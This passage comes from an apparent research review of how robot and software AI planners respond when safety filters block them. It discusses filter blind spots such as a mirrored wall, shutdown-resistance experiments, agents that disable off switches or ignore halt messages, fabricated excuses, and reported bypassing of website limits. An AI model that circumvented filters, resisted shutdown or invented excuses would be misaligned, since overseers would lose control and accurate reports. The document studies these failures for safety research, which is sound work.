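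The planner abandoned the other 60 episodes, which lowered the share of completed tasks from 100% to 85%. In all 60, no permitted facility was within reach, so giving up was correct. In the business-class example, by contrast, the agents that booked nothing had overlooked a permitted flight. Both outcomes would lower the number of repeated unsafe proposals and the number of completed tasks.

Luck can have a large effect on results when each task runs only once per condition. In Sankar and colleagues' study, the largest model completed 73 tasks in one condition but not the other. In 51 of these, the filter denied nothing in either condition, so its messages could not have caused the difference.

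Unsafe plans that the filter misses are the hardest to notice because its records look normal. In the business-class task, the booking program rejects the request with a message that an urgent reason is required. Without a filter, agents often invented one. DynaGuard blocked the invented reason in ten runs and allowed it in two, and the filter Progent did not catch it. MENTOR's message suggests booking economy and does not prompt the agent for a reason. With MENTOR, an agent invented a reason in only one run, and MENTOR blocked the call.

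Gaps in the filter can lead to the same result without any invention. Kekatos and colleagues found three programs that could place a protected record without a check on its location. In one live run, an agent came across such a gap by taking permitted steps in an unexpected order. The researchers closed the gaps and now test every program that can place a record. They also tested whether telling an attacker why each attempt was refused made the next one more successful, and found no effect in a small sample.

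*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, identifies the gap between satisfying a specification and being physically safe as the main open problem in checking robot plans. A plan can satisfy every formal rule and still hurt someone if the rules leave out the relevant danger.

### Measurements that separate the four outcomes

An experiment needs to record, for each run, whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything dangerous. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) did this for software agents by splitting completed tasks into safe and unsafe ones. When a language model checked its calls, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of the retail tasks. It completed only 0.6% without breaking a rule, although the checker caught 94.1% of the rule-breaking calls the agent proposed. Most violations involved customer or order numbers that the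 agent had made up.

In that study, fewer than 5% of rejections across all the agents tested were followed directly by another, so a count of repeated rejections would have looked reassuring. The checker let the third rejected attempt through, which a safety filter on a robot should not do, but this happened in only 28 episodes. Most of the violations must therefore have been in calls that the checker approved.

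Researchers should measure danger without using the filter's rule, because any unsafe plan the filter misses satisfies that rule. In the corridor, they could record the smallest gap between the person and any part of the robot or its load, and the robot's speed at that moment. For a walking robot, they could count falls and near-falls.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured interventions and harm separately in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They gave simulated household robots disguised instructions to do something harmful, such as starting a fire. Without a filter, 47.7% of the instructions led to the harm. AgentSpec and RoboGuard each failed to intervene in about four-fifths of the episodes. Harm still fell, to 35.6% with AgentSpec and much further, to 23.9%, with RoboGuard, which asks the planner for a new plan after a violation.

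The benchmark attributes RoboGuard's result to replanning. If the figures mean what they appear to, that can't be the full explanation, because RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of episodes while harm fell by 24 percentage points. RoboSafe, the strictest filter tested, cut harm to 5.8%, but it also interfered with 91% of harmless instructions. With it, the robots completed only 11.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64.8% without a filter. If only harm were measured, RoboSafe would look like the best filter by far.

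To tell sensible abandonment from stalling, researchers have to know which tasks the robot could have completed safely. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, identified these tasks for a simulated planner without a language model, which could reach its goal in 109 of 150 episodes. They used only those 109 to calculate the shares of runs that reached the goal or stopped without reaching it, but counted collisions over all 150. They also recorded how many of the 109 runs triggered the filter's brake. A study of explanations could use the same categories and add tasks with no safe solution.

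To rule out luck, researchers need repeated runs from the same starting point. A simulator can save the moment when the filter intervenes and restart from it many times, with the person moving the same way each time. Researchers could give the planner no message, a bare denial, a general reminder to be careful, or a full explanation. If the planner resends its old command and succeeds because the person has left, the explanation did not cause the success. Sankar and colleagues used matched starting points in a second benchmark but did not include a bare-denial condition.

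Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If the true gain in completed tasks is two percentage points, as in Sankar and colleagues' results, a similar experiment would need roughly 4,800 tasks per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. Small studies can also miss rare dangerous plans. If an explanation led a robot to an undetected unsafe plan in one run out of ten, a 20-run study would still have a 12% chance of including no such plans.

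## Why an agent might avoid the filter instead of the hazard

Telling a safer plan from one that merely escapes the filter takes definitions that don't rely on the filter's own verdict.

### Caution, circumvention and repetition

Job applicants face a similar choice when software screens them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company whose software favours programmers with many open-source contributions. An applicant can respond by contributing more. The paper calls this improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, so that the applicant's skill rises along with the score. It calls it gaming if good programmers simply tend to contribute more, so that only the score rises.

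A robot planner can also change the filter's verdict with or without changing the danger. Two numbers describe each plan:

- T is the chance that the plan triggers the filter.
- D is the chance that the plan would injure someone if the robot ran it with the filter switched off.

D and T are both estimates from the information available when the planner chooses, so a lucky outcome does not make a plan count as safer. Let d be the highest acceptable value of D, and suppose the filter was right to stop the old plan, whose D was above d. The new plan is cautious replanning if its D is at most d. If its D is still above d, the new plan is circumvention if T has fallen and a repeated unsafe proposal if T has not. Stopping and reporting normally counts as cautious.

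To test these definitions, suppose that one wall of the delivery robot's corridor is a mirror, and that when the robot drives close to the mirror, reflections keep the filter's laser from detecting a person.

| New plan | Chance of triggering the filter (T) | Chance of injury without the filter (D) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the person has left, then continue | Low | Low | Cautious |
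| Take the north corridor | Low | Low, if it is empty | Cautious |
| Ask the person to move, and continue once they have | Low | Low | Cautious |
| Pass the person close to the mirrored wall | Low | High | Circumvention |
| Order "go to the end of the corridor" again | High | High | Repeated proposal |

Small differences in wording can change the verdict. "Wait 30 seconds, then continue" has a higher D than "wait until the person has left", because the person may still be there after 30 seconds.

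These definitions don't depend on the planner's motive. A planner that has no information about the laser and picks the mirrored wall because it is the shortest line still circumvents the filter. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a broader test for software agents that meet a write-protected file. An action counts as circumvention if it got round the block or was meant to, unless the user authorised it. Investigating the cause of the block doesn't count, and neither does reporting it and stopping. A robot planner should likewise be free to ask why the robot stopped.

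Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that rewards only improvement is as hard as working out what causes what. The filter's laser reading is only a sign of danger, so the robot can increase the measured gap either by keeping away from the person or by driving where the laser misreads. But Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on a sign can still lead to improvement if changing the cause is the easier way to change the sign. A short, clear detour therefore makes the robot more likely to keep away from the person, even if the filter has a blind spot.

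### When the filter is wrong

Suppose the "person" is a life-size cardboard figure. The robot's original plan was harmless, so its D was below d from the start. Passing the figure along the mirrored wall leaves no hazard in place and is not circumvention under the definitions above. Under the software-agent audit, a deliberate bypass would still count as circumvention if nobody had authorised it.

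A good reason for the stricter rule is that the filter is there to protect people from the planner's mistakes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 interventions are false alarms, and the planner correctly identifies 95% of real people and 95% of false alarms. If it bypasses the filter whenever it judges an alarm false, it does so 860 times. More than 99% of these bypasses are harmless, but in five of them the planner has misjudged the alarm and a real person is in front of the robot.

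A better response is to stop and send a message such as "The robot has stopped for what looks like a cardboard figure. Please check." This takes some time, but it lets the planner question the filter's verdict without acting against it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) makes a similar distinction in examining how language models respond when users want to evade unjust or absurd rules. It scores whether an answer gives usable help with the evasion separately from whether it considers that the rule may not deserve compliance.

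### A model of agents whose actions get changed

The standard model of an agent's situation in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, a reward R for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In this model, the agent always executes the action the policy selects.

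Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption by adding one function:

> P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes action a in state s, given policy π

A modified-action Markov decision process adds P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary Markov decision process. This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a filter, it equals π(a | s). With a filter that always blocks crossing, P_A(cross | π, s) is zero whatever the policy. Langlois and Everitt call the proposed policy, π, the virtual policy and the executed policy, π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s), the empirical policy. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other situations.

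Several definitions of the best policy are equivalent in an ordinary Markov decision process, but not once a filter changes actions. Langlois and Everitt prove one proposition for each of four definitions.

Reward maximisation selects the policy with the highest expected total reward. The rewards come from executed actions, so this policy is the best one for a world that includes the filter. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and build on those that score well, also aim to maximise expected total reward.

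Bellman optimality assigns a value Q to each action instead:

> Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The value Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states (E). The policy picks the action with the highest Q. Since P_A does not appear in the equation, the solution is the best policy for a world without the filter. Q-learning, a common algorithm, has this objective.

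The last two objectives replace the best next action with the one the policy takes next. If a′ comes from the proposed policy, the solution again ignores the filter. If a′ comes from the executed policy, Q is the true value of executing an action now and continuing under the filter. The agent selects the action with the highest Q as if that action were certain to be executed, so it accounts for later interventions but ignores one that may happen immediately. This objective sometimes has no solution. Langlois and Everitt call the algorithms for these two objectives Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa, after the standard Sarsa algorithm.

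They then identify two incentives. An adversarial state incentive is a reason to steer towards states with less intervention, for example by hiding from a supervisor or driving to the mirrored wall. An adversarial policy incentive is a reason to shape the policy so that it immediately triggers less intervention. For example, if a shield blocks the skill "enter corridor" but not "follow wall", the agent can propose following the wall into the same corridor. Reward maximisation creates both incentives, the executed-policy objective creates only the state incentive, and the other two objectives create neither.

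"Adversarial" is a misleading word for some of this behaviour. A robot that stays out of a corridor while a person is in it also steers towards states where the filter intervenes less. The propositions establish whether an agent responds to the filter, but not whether its response is safe.

### Three routes past one person

Suppose the robot can cross in front of the person for a reward of 10, pass along the mirrored wall for 9, or take the north corridor for 6. The filter always blocks the crossing, and a blocked robot earns 0. The table also shows what happens if the reward includes a penalty of 20 for endangering the person.

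| Route | No filter | With filter | No filter, danger costs 20 | With filter, danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross in front of the person | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Pass along the mirrored wall | 9 | 9 | −11 | −11 |
| Take the north corridor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent that plans as if there were no filter uses the first column of rewards, so it proposes crossing every time and earns 0. A reward maximiser uses the second column and takes the mirrored wall for 9. Once the rewards account for the danger, both agents take the north corridor, which fixes both the repeated proposal and the circumvention.

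The example assumes a single choice with known rewards, a filter that never misses a crossing and never blocks the other routes, and no option to wait. It also assumes that the agent that ignores the filter already knows that crossing is worth 10. The agent could get this value from an engineer's model of the building or from training before the filter was installed, but it cannot learn the value while the filter blocks every crossing. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the unfiltered solution only if the agent keeps executing every action in every state. If a Q-learning agent starts with all values at zero and the filter already on, the value of crossing stays at zero. The agent then settles on the mirrored wall because it is the best route the agent has completed, even though the agent has no incentive to avoid the filter.

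Empirical Sarsa behaves differently when the choice takes two steps. Suppose the robot first picks an approach (the middle of the corridor, the mirrored wall or the north corridor), and the filter intervenes only once the robot is near the person. The algorithm learns that the middle leads to a blocked crossing with a value of 0, so the robot approaches along the wall. If the robot starts in the middle, however, it keeps proposing to cross.

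The penalty of 20 is larger than it needs to be. The wall is worth three points more than the north corridor, so the agent takes the north corridor if it expects to lose more than three points to the danger. If the penalty for an injury is 1,000, the agent takes the north corridor when it estimates the chance of injury at above 0.3%.

Closing the blind spot has the same effect as counting the danger. A perfect filter would also block the mirrored wall, so the reward maximiser would take the north corridor for a reward of 6. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the agent's environment and proves that, in reinforcement learning too, a perfect filter does not lower the best performance a safe agent can reach. An agent can circumvent a filter only if the filter fails to detect a hazard or its designers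 did not define that hazard as unsafe.

Real filters can let violations through. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks with five training runs each. A predictive filter prevented every violation, while a filter that used only a learned estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than in the unfiltered baselines.

### What trained agents did

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent asks to do a task in simulation or for real, and gets the opposite in 10% of episodes. The reward for completing the task properly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while the reward for exploiting a flaw in the scoring is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts for real, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets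 a penalty of 3. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

| Algorithm | Choice | Action in simulation | Proposed action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

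Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies found the highest-scoring policy, which behaves well in the supervisor's test and exploits the flaw in the scoring afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their poor scores, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

In a second environment, where a supervisor could stop the agent, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it. But ignoring interventions has a drawback. In a third environment, the agent could drink whisky that made its later moves partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions does so whether they come from a supervisor or from damage to the agent. Langlois and Everitt also cite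 *Trial without Error* (2017), in which an agent learned to defeat a filter that was a trained neural network.

### Interruptions that should not teach anything

The preference for agents that ignore interventions goes back to Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They describe a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes brought in.

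In a smaller example from the same paper, one choice gives a reward of 1 per step but leads to a state where an operator may force a step with a reward of 0. The other choice gives 0.9 per step and never leads to an interruption. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, the first choice totals 2 and the second 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first total drops below 1.75, and a reward maximiser switches to the second choice.

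An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa can have it after a small change. Interruptions must not be certain during learning, or the agent may never try the actions it needs to learn about. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. It attributes the difference between the algorithms to whether they learn the value of the policy they are following. Langlois and Everitt give a counterexample, Virtual Sarsa, which learns the value of the policy it is following and still ignores interruptions.

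A safely interruptible delivery robot would keep proposing to cross. That is harmless while the filter works, but the parcel never arrives. Rain is no evidence of whether the warehouse robot's plan was good, whereas a person in the corridor is a reason for the delivery robot to change its plan. Orseau and Armstrong leave open a case closer to this one, in which the agent gets advance notice of an interruption. The agent should then prepare for the interruption without resisting it, which they think may need a completely different solution.

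### A language model that only reads the report

These results describe where training leads if it runs long enough. When a language model reads intervention feedback in its prompt, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change, so none of the convergence proofs apply. The model may also have no single reward to maximise, and its earlier training usually included a lot about avoiding harm.

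The distinction between planning with and without the filter does carry over. A planner with no information about the filter evaluates crossing as if the robot will cross. The simulated planner that Mootz and colleagues tested, which contains no language model, works this way. After every brake, it replans with a world model that the researchers didn't change when they added the filter.

Intervention feedback removes this ignorance. Langlois and Everitt point out that even Q-learning takes interventions into account if it observes the action before it was modified. The intervention then becomes part of how the world responds to a proposal. A message such as "You ordered the robot forward, and the filter stopped it" gives a language model the same information. This makes repeating the order less attractive, but gives the model no reason to prefer the north corridor to the mirrored wall. *SafeTap*'s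 planner repeated far fewer unsafe proposals after explanations, which fits the prediction about repetition but leaves open whether explanations help a planner choose between the alternatives.

A language model can also improve by trial and error within its prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a task, then repeatedly showed them all their earlier answers with a numerical score for each. The answers improved over the rounds on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments, without any change to the weights. Performance dropped when the researchers left out the scores. In one version, they told the model every other round to give an answer unlike all its previous ones.

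A robot planner that keeps receiving "blocked, try something else" is in a similar position, with the absence of a block serving as its score. By trying different plans, it could find a blind spot in the filter, such as the mirrored wall. But Song and colleagues gave their models many attempts at tasks with nothing at stake, whereas a robot may get only a few replans before someone steps in. A planner is more likely to find a blind spot quickly if the message or the camera image points to it.

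### If the planner is later trained on these episodes

Developers may train the next version of the planner on the robot's saved episodes. If they reward parcel delivery and leave the filter on, the training favours the mirrored wall, as it does for any reward maximiser. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, among those that are not safely interruptible without changes. Training the planner to copy only successful episodes has the same weakness. If "successful" means that the parcel arrived and the filter did not intervene, the training set includes episodes from both the north corridor and the mirrored wall.

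Penalising each intervention discourages repeated proposals but does not affect the choice between caution and circumvention. With a penalty of 5, the reward for crossing falls from 0 to −5, but the wall still yields 9 and the north corridor 6.

Penalties can work when the filter has no such gap. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) end the learner's episode at the first intervention and subtract one point. They prove that the best policy under this scheme never triggers the filter, provided every state has at least one action the filter allows. If the filter also never underestimates the risk, a well-trained policy is almost as safe as the filter's fallback, even when it runs without the filter. The mirrored wall violates the second condition because the filter estimates almost no risk there.

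*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that a model learned to evade an imperfect monitor when it was penalised each time the monitor detected cheating. Simulated monitors that were less accurate but made unrelated errors gave better results. A model can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot, such as a failure to detect mirrored walls, but not misses that occur at random.

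In a simulator, developers know exactly where every person is, so they don't need to rely on the filter's verdict. They can penalize actual danger instead, which ranks the north corridor first once the expected penalty exceeds three points. They can also reward asking for help. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models to choose between acting and asking, while a second model in the human's role chose between trusting and overseeing. Unnecessary checks reduced both models' reward, so asking about everything was not the best policy.

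### The argument for expecting circumvention

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to reduce the chance that people override it, almost whatever the goal is. Applied to a robot planner and its filter, the argument has five premises:

1. The planner ranks plans by how well they complete the instruction.
2. An intervention makes completion less likely.
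3. The planner treats an intervention as an obstacle, and not as evidence of danger or a correction of its own mistake.
4. Some plan triggers the filter less, remains dangerous, and completes the instruction better than any safe plan.
5. The planner gives the danger too little weight to change the ranking.

If all five hold, the planner chooses circumvention. Premise 2 is the least controversial, since a blocked robot delivers nothing.

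Premise 1 may not describe a language model well. Clark's argument requires complete and consistent preferences, and Clark accepts that it does not apply to an agent deliberately designed with incomplete preferences. People also disagree about how many current systems treat their goals as settled. But the argument can apply during one delivery even if the planner has no stable goal of its own. An instruction to deliver the parcel as fast as possible may be enough.

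Premise 3 fails if the planner is unsure what its users want. An intervention is then evidence that they would object to the plan, and Clark agrees that such an agent can prefer to defer. Premise 4 fails if the filter has no gap, if the planner cannot find one, or if a safe route is just as good.

Making the planner care about people, which seems to be the simplest fix that premise 5 offers, might not stop it from avoiding the filter. Clark argues that an agent that cares about human welfare can still gain by making overrides rarer, because that need not hurt anyone. In the case of the cardboard figure, a planner that gives full weight to injuries would not knowingly drive at a person, but it might still bypass the filter whenever it was confident that nobody was there.

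### The argument for expecting caution

The opposite argument starts from the fact that the filter may have information the planner lacks:

1. The intervention reveals a danger that the planner had not taken into account.
2. The message describes the danger and not only the rule that the robot triggered.
3. The planner believes the message.
4. The planner gives the danger enough weight to accept a slower delivery.
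5. A safer plan is available, or the planner may stop and report.

The first premise is false if the planner had already seen the person and judged that there was room to pass. The only new information in the message is then the distance at which the filter acts. The second premise is false if the message gives only a denial or only a clearance limit.

False alarms weaken premise 3. Suppose the danger subtracts 20 points if the person is real, but after weeks of stopping for cardboard figures the planner estimates only a 10% chance that the person is real. The expected loss is 2 points, so the mirrored wall is worth 7 and still beats the north corridor's 6. The planner switches only when its estimate is above 15%. A more precise message, such as "the person moved two seconds ago", could raise the estimate above that level. If the planner's record of past alarms shows which ones an operator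 confirmed as false, the planner also has a reason to take the others seriously.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on the model and its instructions, and only experiments can settle it. Developers partly determine whether premise 5 holds. If the software treats every undelivered parcel as a failure and keeps requesting another plan, the planner has no cautious option once no safe routes remain.

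## What language-model agents do when they are blocked

Only experiments can show whether a planner responds to a filter's report by being more cautious or by circumventing the filter, and nobody appears to have published a direct test. In such a test, researchers would have a language-model planner control a robot with a barrier filter, or another filter from control theory, and report each intervention to the planner. They would then check whether its next plan avoided the hazard or only the filter. *SafeTap* comes closest, but Rodríguez and Sánchez counted repeated unsafe proposals and did not look for circumvention.

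The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from a robot with a shutdown button and from software agents that met denials, requests to stop, or rules they could not all obey at once. Results from software may not carry over to robots, even with the same model. In one example from *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that covers settings from chat to simulated robot control, a model refused a hazardous request to light a candle in every chat episode but lit the candle in every simulator episode. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found a similar gap in a scenario about leaking confidential files. A model almost always refused when it had to choose between performing the harmful action and refusing, but it chose the harmful action in all ten samples when it could respond with a tool call. Tests of a robot planner therefore have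 to record the commands the planner issues, because its answers to questions can be misleading.

### A robot dog with a shutdown button

The most relevant test on a physical robot is in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* A language model had the task of patrolling a room with a robot dog, using images from the dog's camera to issue movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" that would shut the robot down at its next action if pressed.

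When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 trials in simulation. Ten physical trials are too few to show that models are more careful with real hardware, because 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicitly telling the model to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

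These shutdown-button rates may not fully apply to safety filters. The button ends the whole patrol, while a filter blocks some commands and usually leaves others open, so a planner has less to gain from resisting a filter. The model also had access to the software that handled the shutdown. A planner that can only send waypoints to a separate filter cannot interfere with the filter's software, and would have to find a plan that the filter fails to stop.

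Also, nobody would have been hurt if the dog had kept patrolling, so the model was resisting a person's decision rather than ignoring a danger. A message that a person is in the way gives a planner a reason to stop that the button did not.

### Whether clearer instructions are enough

Palisade Research had already run a version of this test with software alone. A model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it received a warning that the next request would trigger a shutdown and prevent it from finishing. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown.

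Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that unclear priorities explain this result. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied the instructions, and ran 1,000 episodes of each version. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately made the next request, thereby allowing the shutdown.

| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
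| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same statement, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

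The 7% figure overstates how common resistance was, because this strict measure also counted a model as non-compliant if it tried to submit its answers early or save its work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply despite the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress. Resistance disappeared when the instructions ranked the shutdown above the task, and also when the shutdown no longer interfered with the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 episodes with the clarified instructions.

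The researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. A thousand episodes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the behaviour could return in a different environment. The models may also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply with the original instructions, its reasoning mentioned in a third of episodes that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. With the advance warning, there were far fewer failures, but the reasoning mentioned this possibility in 89% of them.

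A commenter on the post objected that another explanation fits the results equally well. A model may infer that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, and still comply when an instruction explicitly forbids it. If so, the clarified instruction suppresses one result of that reasoning without changing the reasoning itself, and developers would have to write a new instruction for each unwanted behaviour. Someone replying in the same discussion distinguished avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from a general drive to survive, and argued that the experiment gives evidence only of the first.

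The narrower motive is enough to cause trouble in a delivery robot, so the objection matters more for choosing a remedy. An instruction such as "if the filter stops you in front of a person, wait" covers the corridor case, but the planner may not apply it to other situations, such as a person hidden behind a trolley.

A larger study appears to weaken the case for clear instructions. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. Interference varied widely between models and also depended on how the instruction was worded.

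The two sets of results are compatible, because telling a model not to interfere is different from telling it which instruction takes priority when two conflict. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade Research's clarified prompts in their own environment, and those prompts worked less well than the ones the researchers had written. But a robot's developer cannot tell in advance which wording will be good enough for a particular model, and so has to test the instruction on the model that will control the robot.

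Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers write standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for robot planners, because the system prompt is the natural place for a rule such as "accept every intervention by the safety filter".

### A notice before the task and a halt in the middle

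A safety filter prevents a motion regardless of how the planner responds. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested what agents do when they are asked to stop but can still continue. A server displayed a login notice prohibiting automated access and asking any AI agent to disconnect and tell its operator. The agent's password still worked, and its harmless task was to check how much disk space was free.

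In a second test, the agent was partway through a routine server check when it received a halt, a message telling it to issue no further commands. It again had full access and could carry on.

| Model | Withdrew after the notice | Stopped after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

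In most trials, a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced garbled output and never reached the notice. It saw the notice in only three trials and did not withdraw in any of them.

Obeying one kind of message did not predict obeying the other. GPT-4o mini always withdrew at the start and never stopped in the middle, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most likely of the three to stop and the least likely to withdraw. In a further simulated test of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 runs, while the other five, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in only eight of 100 runs combined. Checking that a planner respects a closed corridor before setting off therefore does not show that it will give up the route once it is halfway down.

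The two OpenAI models mentioned the halt in none of 20 trials when Munirathinam attached it to the output of a command, but in all 20 when he put the same text into the conversation as a message. They did not stop in either case, and ran about two and a half more commands on average. Typically, an agent finished the check, wrote its summary and only then noted that someone had asked it to stop.

For a robot, this suggests the monitor should put intervention feedback where the planner treats it as an instruction, not among the sensor readings. It also shows that an acknowledgement is weak evidence of caution, since a planner may write "understood, a person is in the corridor" and still order the next 75-centimetre move.

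Agents distinguished strong notices from weak ones. They never withdrew in the 176 trials where they saw a notice that asked them only to slow down or to be aware of a policy. But in the 100 trials with the purely advisory notice, they never told their operator about it, although they were supposed to acknowledge it. A robot planner may likewise carry on correctly after a minor intervention without reporting it.

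Munirathinam's notices were requests, whereas *Permission Denied* (2026) counted denials when coding agents met enforced blocks. Under a strict security policy, agents had at least one operation denied in 675 of 2,051 trials. Trials that hit the block on network access averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for trials that hit a limit on the agent's privileges. One command may try to open several connections, so ten denials are not necessarily ten decisions by the agent. On tasks affected by the policy, failed trials had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones. This doesn't show that persistence caused the failures, since a task that the policy makes harder would produce more blocked actions and more failures.

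Explaining a denial can reduce this kind of persistence, as it did for Sankar and colleagues' customer-service agents. But agents do not always stop when warned. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенту сказали «нельзя», а он услышал «ищи другой путь»*, reports that agents warned by a filter to stop still reached protected data in 107 of 120 runs in a November 2026 exercise by the security company Irregular.

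### When every honest answer breaks a rule

An agent that stops still has to explain why the task is unfinished, and its explanation may be false. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) studied agents under rules that cannot all be met. They gave GPT-4o the role of a bank employee who had to help a customer with a bill but could not open the billing records. A program blocked access to the records, and a second language model played the increasingly frustrated customer.

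Initially, the agent could get out of the conflict by sharing the information it already had, admitting to being an AI, citing the bank's policy, or taking back something it had said earlier. In 360 turns under these conditions, it never invented an excuse. However, the ways out that the paper calls honest included 62 data leaks and 26 breaks of the assigned role, so the agent sometimes resolved the conflict by breaking a different rule.

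The researchers then ran eight sessions of 60 turns each, four with some of the exits closed and four with all of them closed. The agent invented excuses in three sessions of each kind. It did so in 14 of 240 turns with some exits closed and in 71 of 240 with all of them closed. In one exchange from a shorter run, the agent could see only a screen with a loading symbol, but it told the customer that a hand-off between two computer systems was taking longer than expected. Rodríguez and colleagues call inventing such excuses constraint-evasive fabrication.

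The paper tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so its rates are weak evidence about current planners. The prompts also encouraged fabrication. Some gave the agent permission to offer plausible explanations or hinted at excuses, and the harshest ones contained fragments of error messages, which the agent completed. Permission and hints were not enough on their own to produce fabrication, since some of the 360 clean turns included them. But every condition that removed the agent's other options also included them.

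When some of their ways out were blocked, agents in four roles fabricated answers, but an agent in the role of a compliance officer did not. Its formal manner let it say that a matter was under review or that it was not authorised to comment. This suggests that giving agents an acceptable way to decline may reduce fabrication.

When the researchers gave the agent the true billing figures before it had invented anything, it used them, but it ignored them in four trials in which it had already made up excuses in at least two turns. Each condition had only one trial, so this result is only suggestive. If the effect holds, a robot's monitor should report the real cause of a stop before the planner has to explain the delay to anyone.

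None of these excuses gave access to the billing records. On a robot, the equivalent would be a planner that correctly stops in front of the person but then reports that a door is locked. The operator gets a false reason for the stop and may send someone to repair the door, so this differs from the "stop and report" of cautious replanning. It isn't circumvention either, because nobody is in danger. The filter's log, which the planner does not write, would show the mistake.

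### What the companies reported in October 2026

The experiments used staged conflicts, but AI companies have also described cases from their own work. In *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Southern (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. In most of these cases, Claude found a way around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

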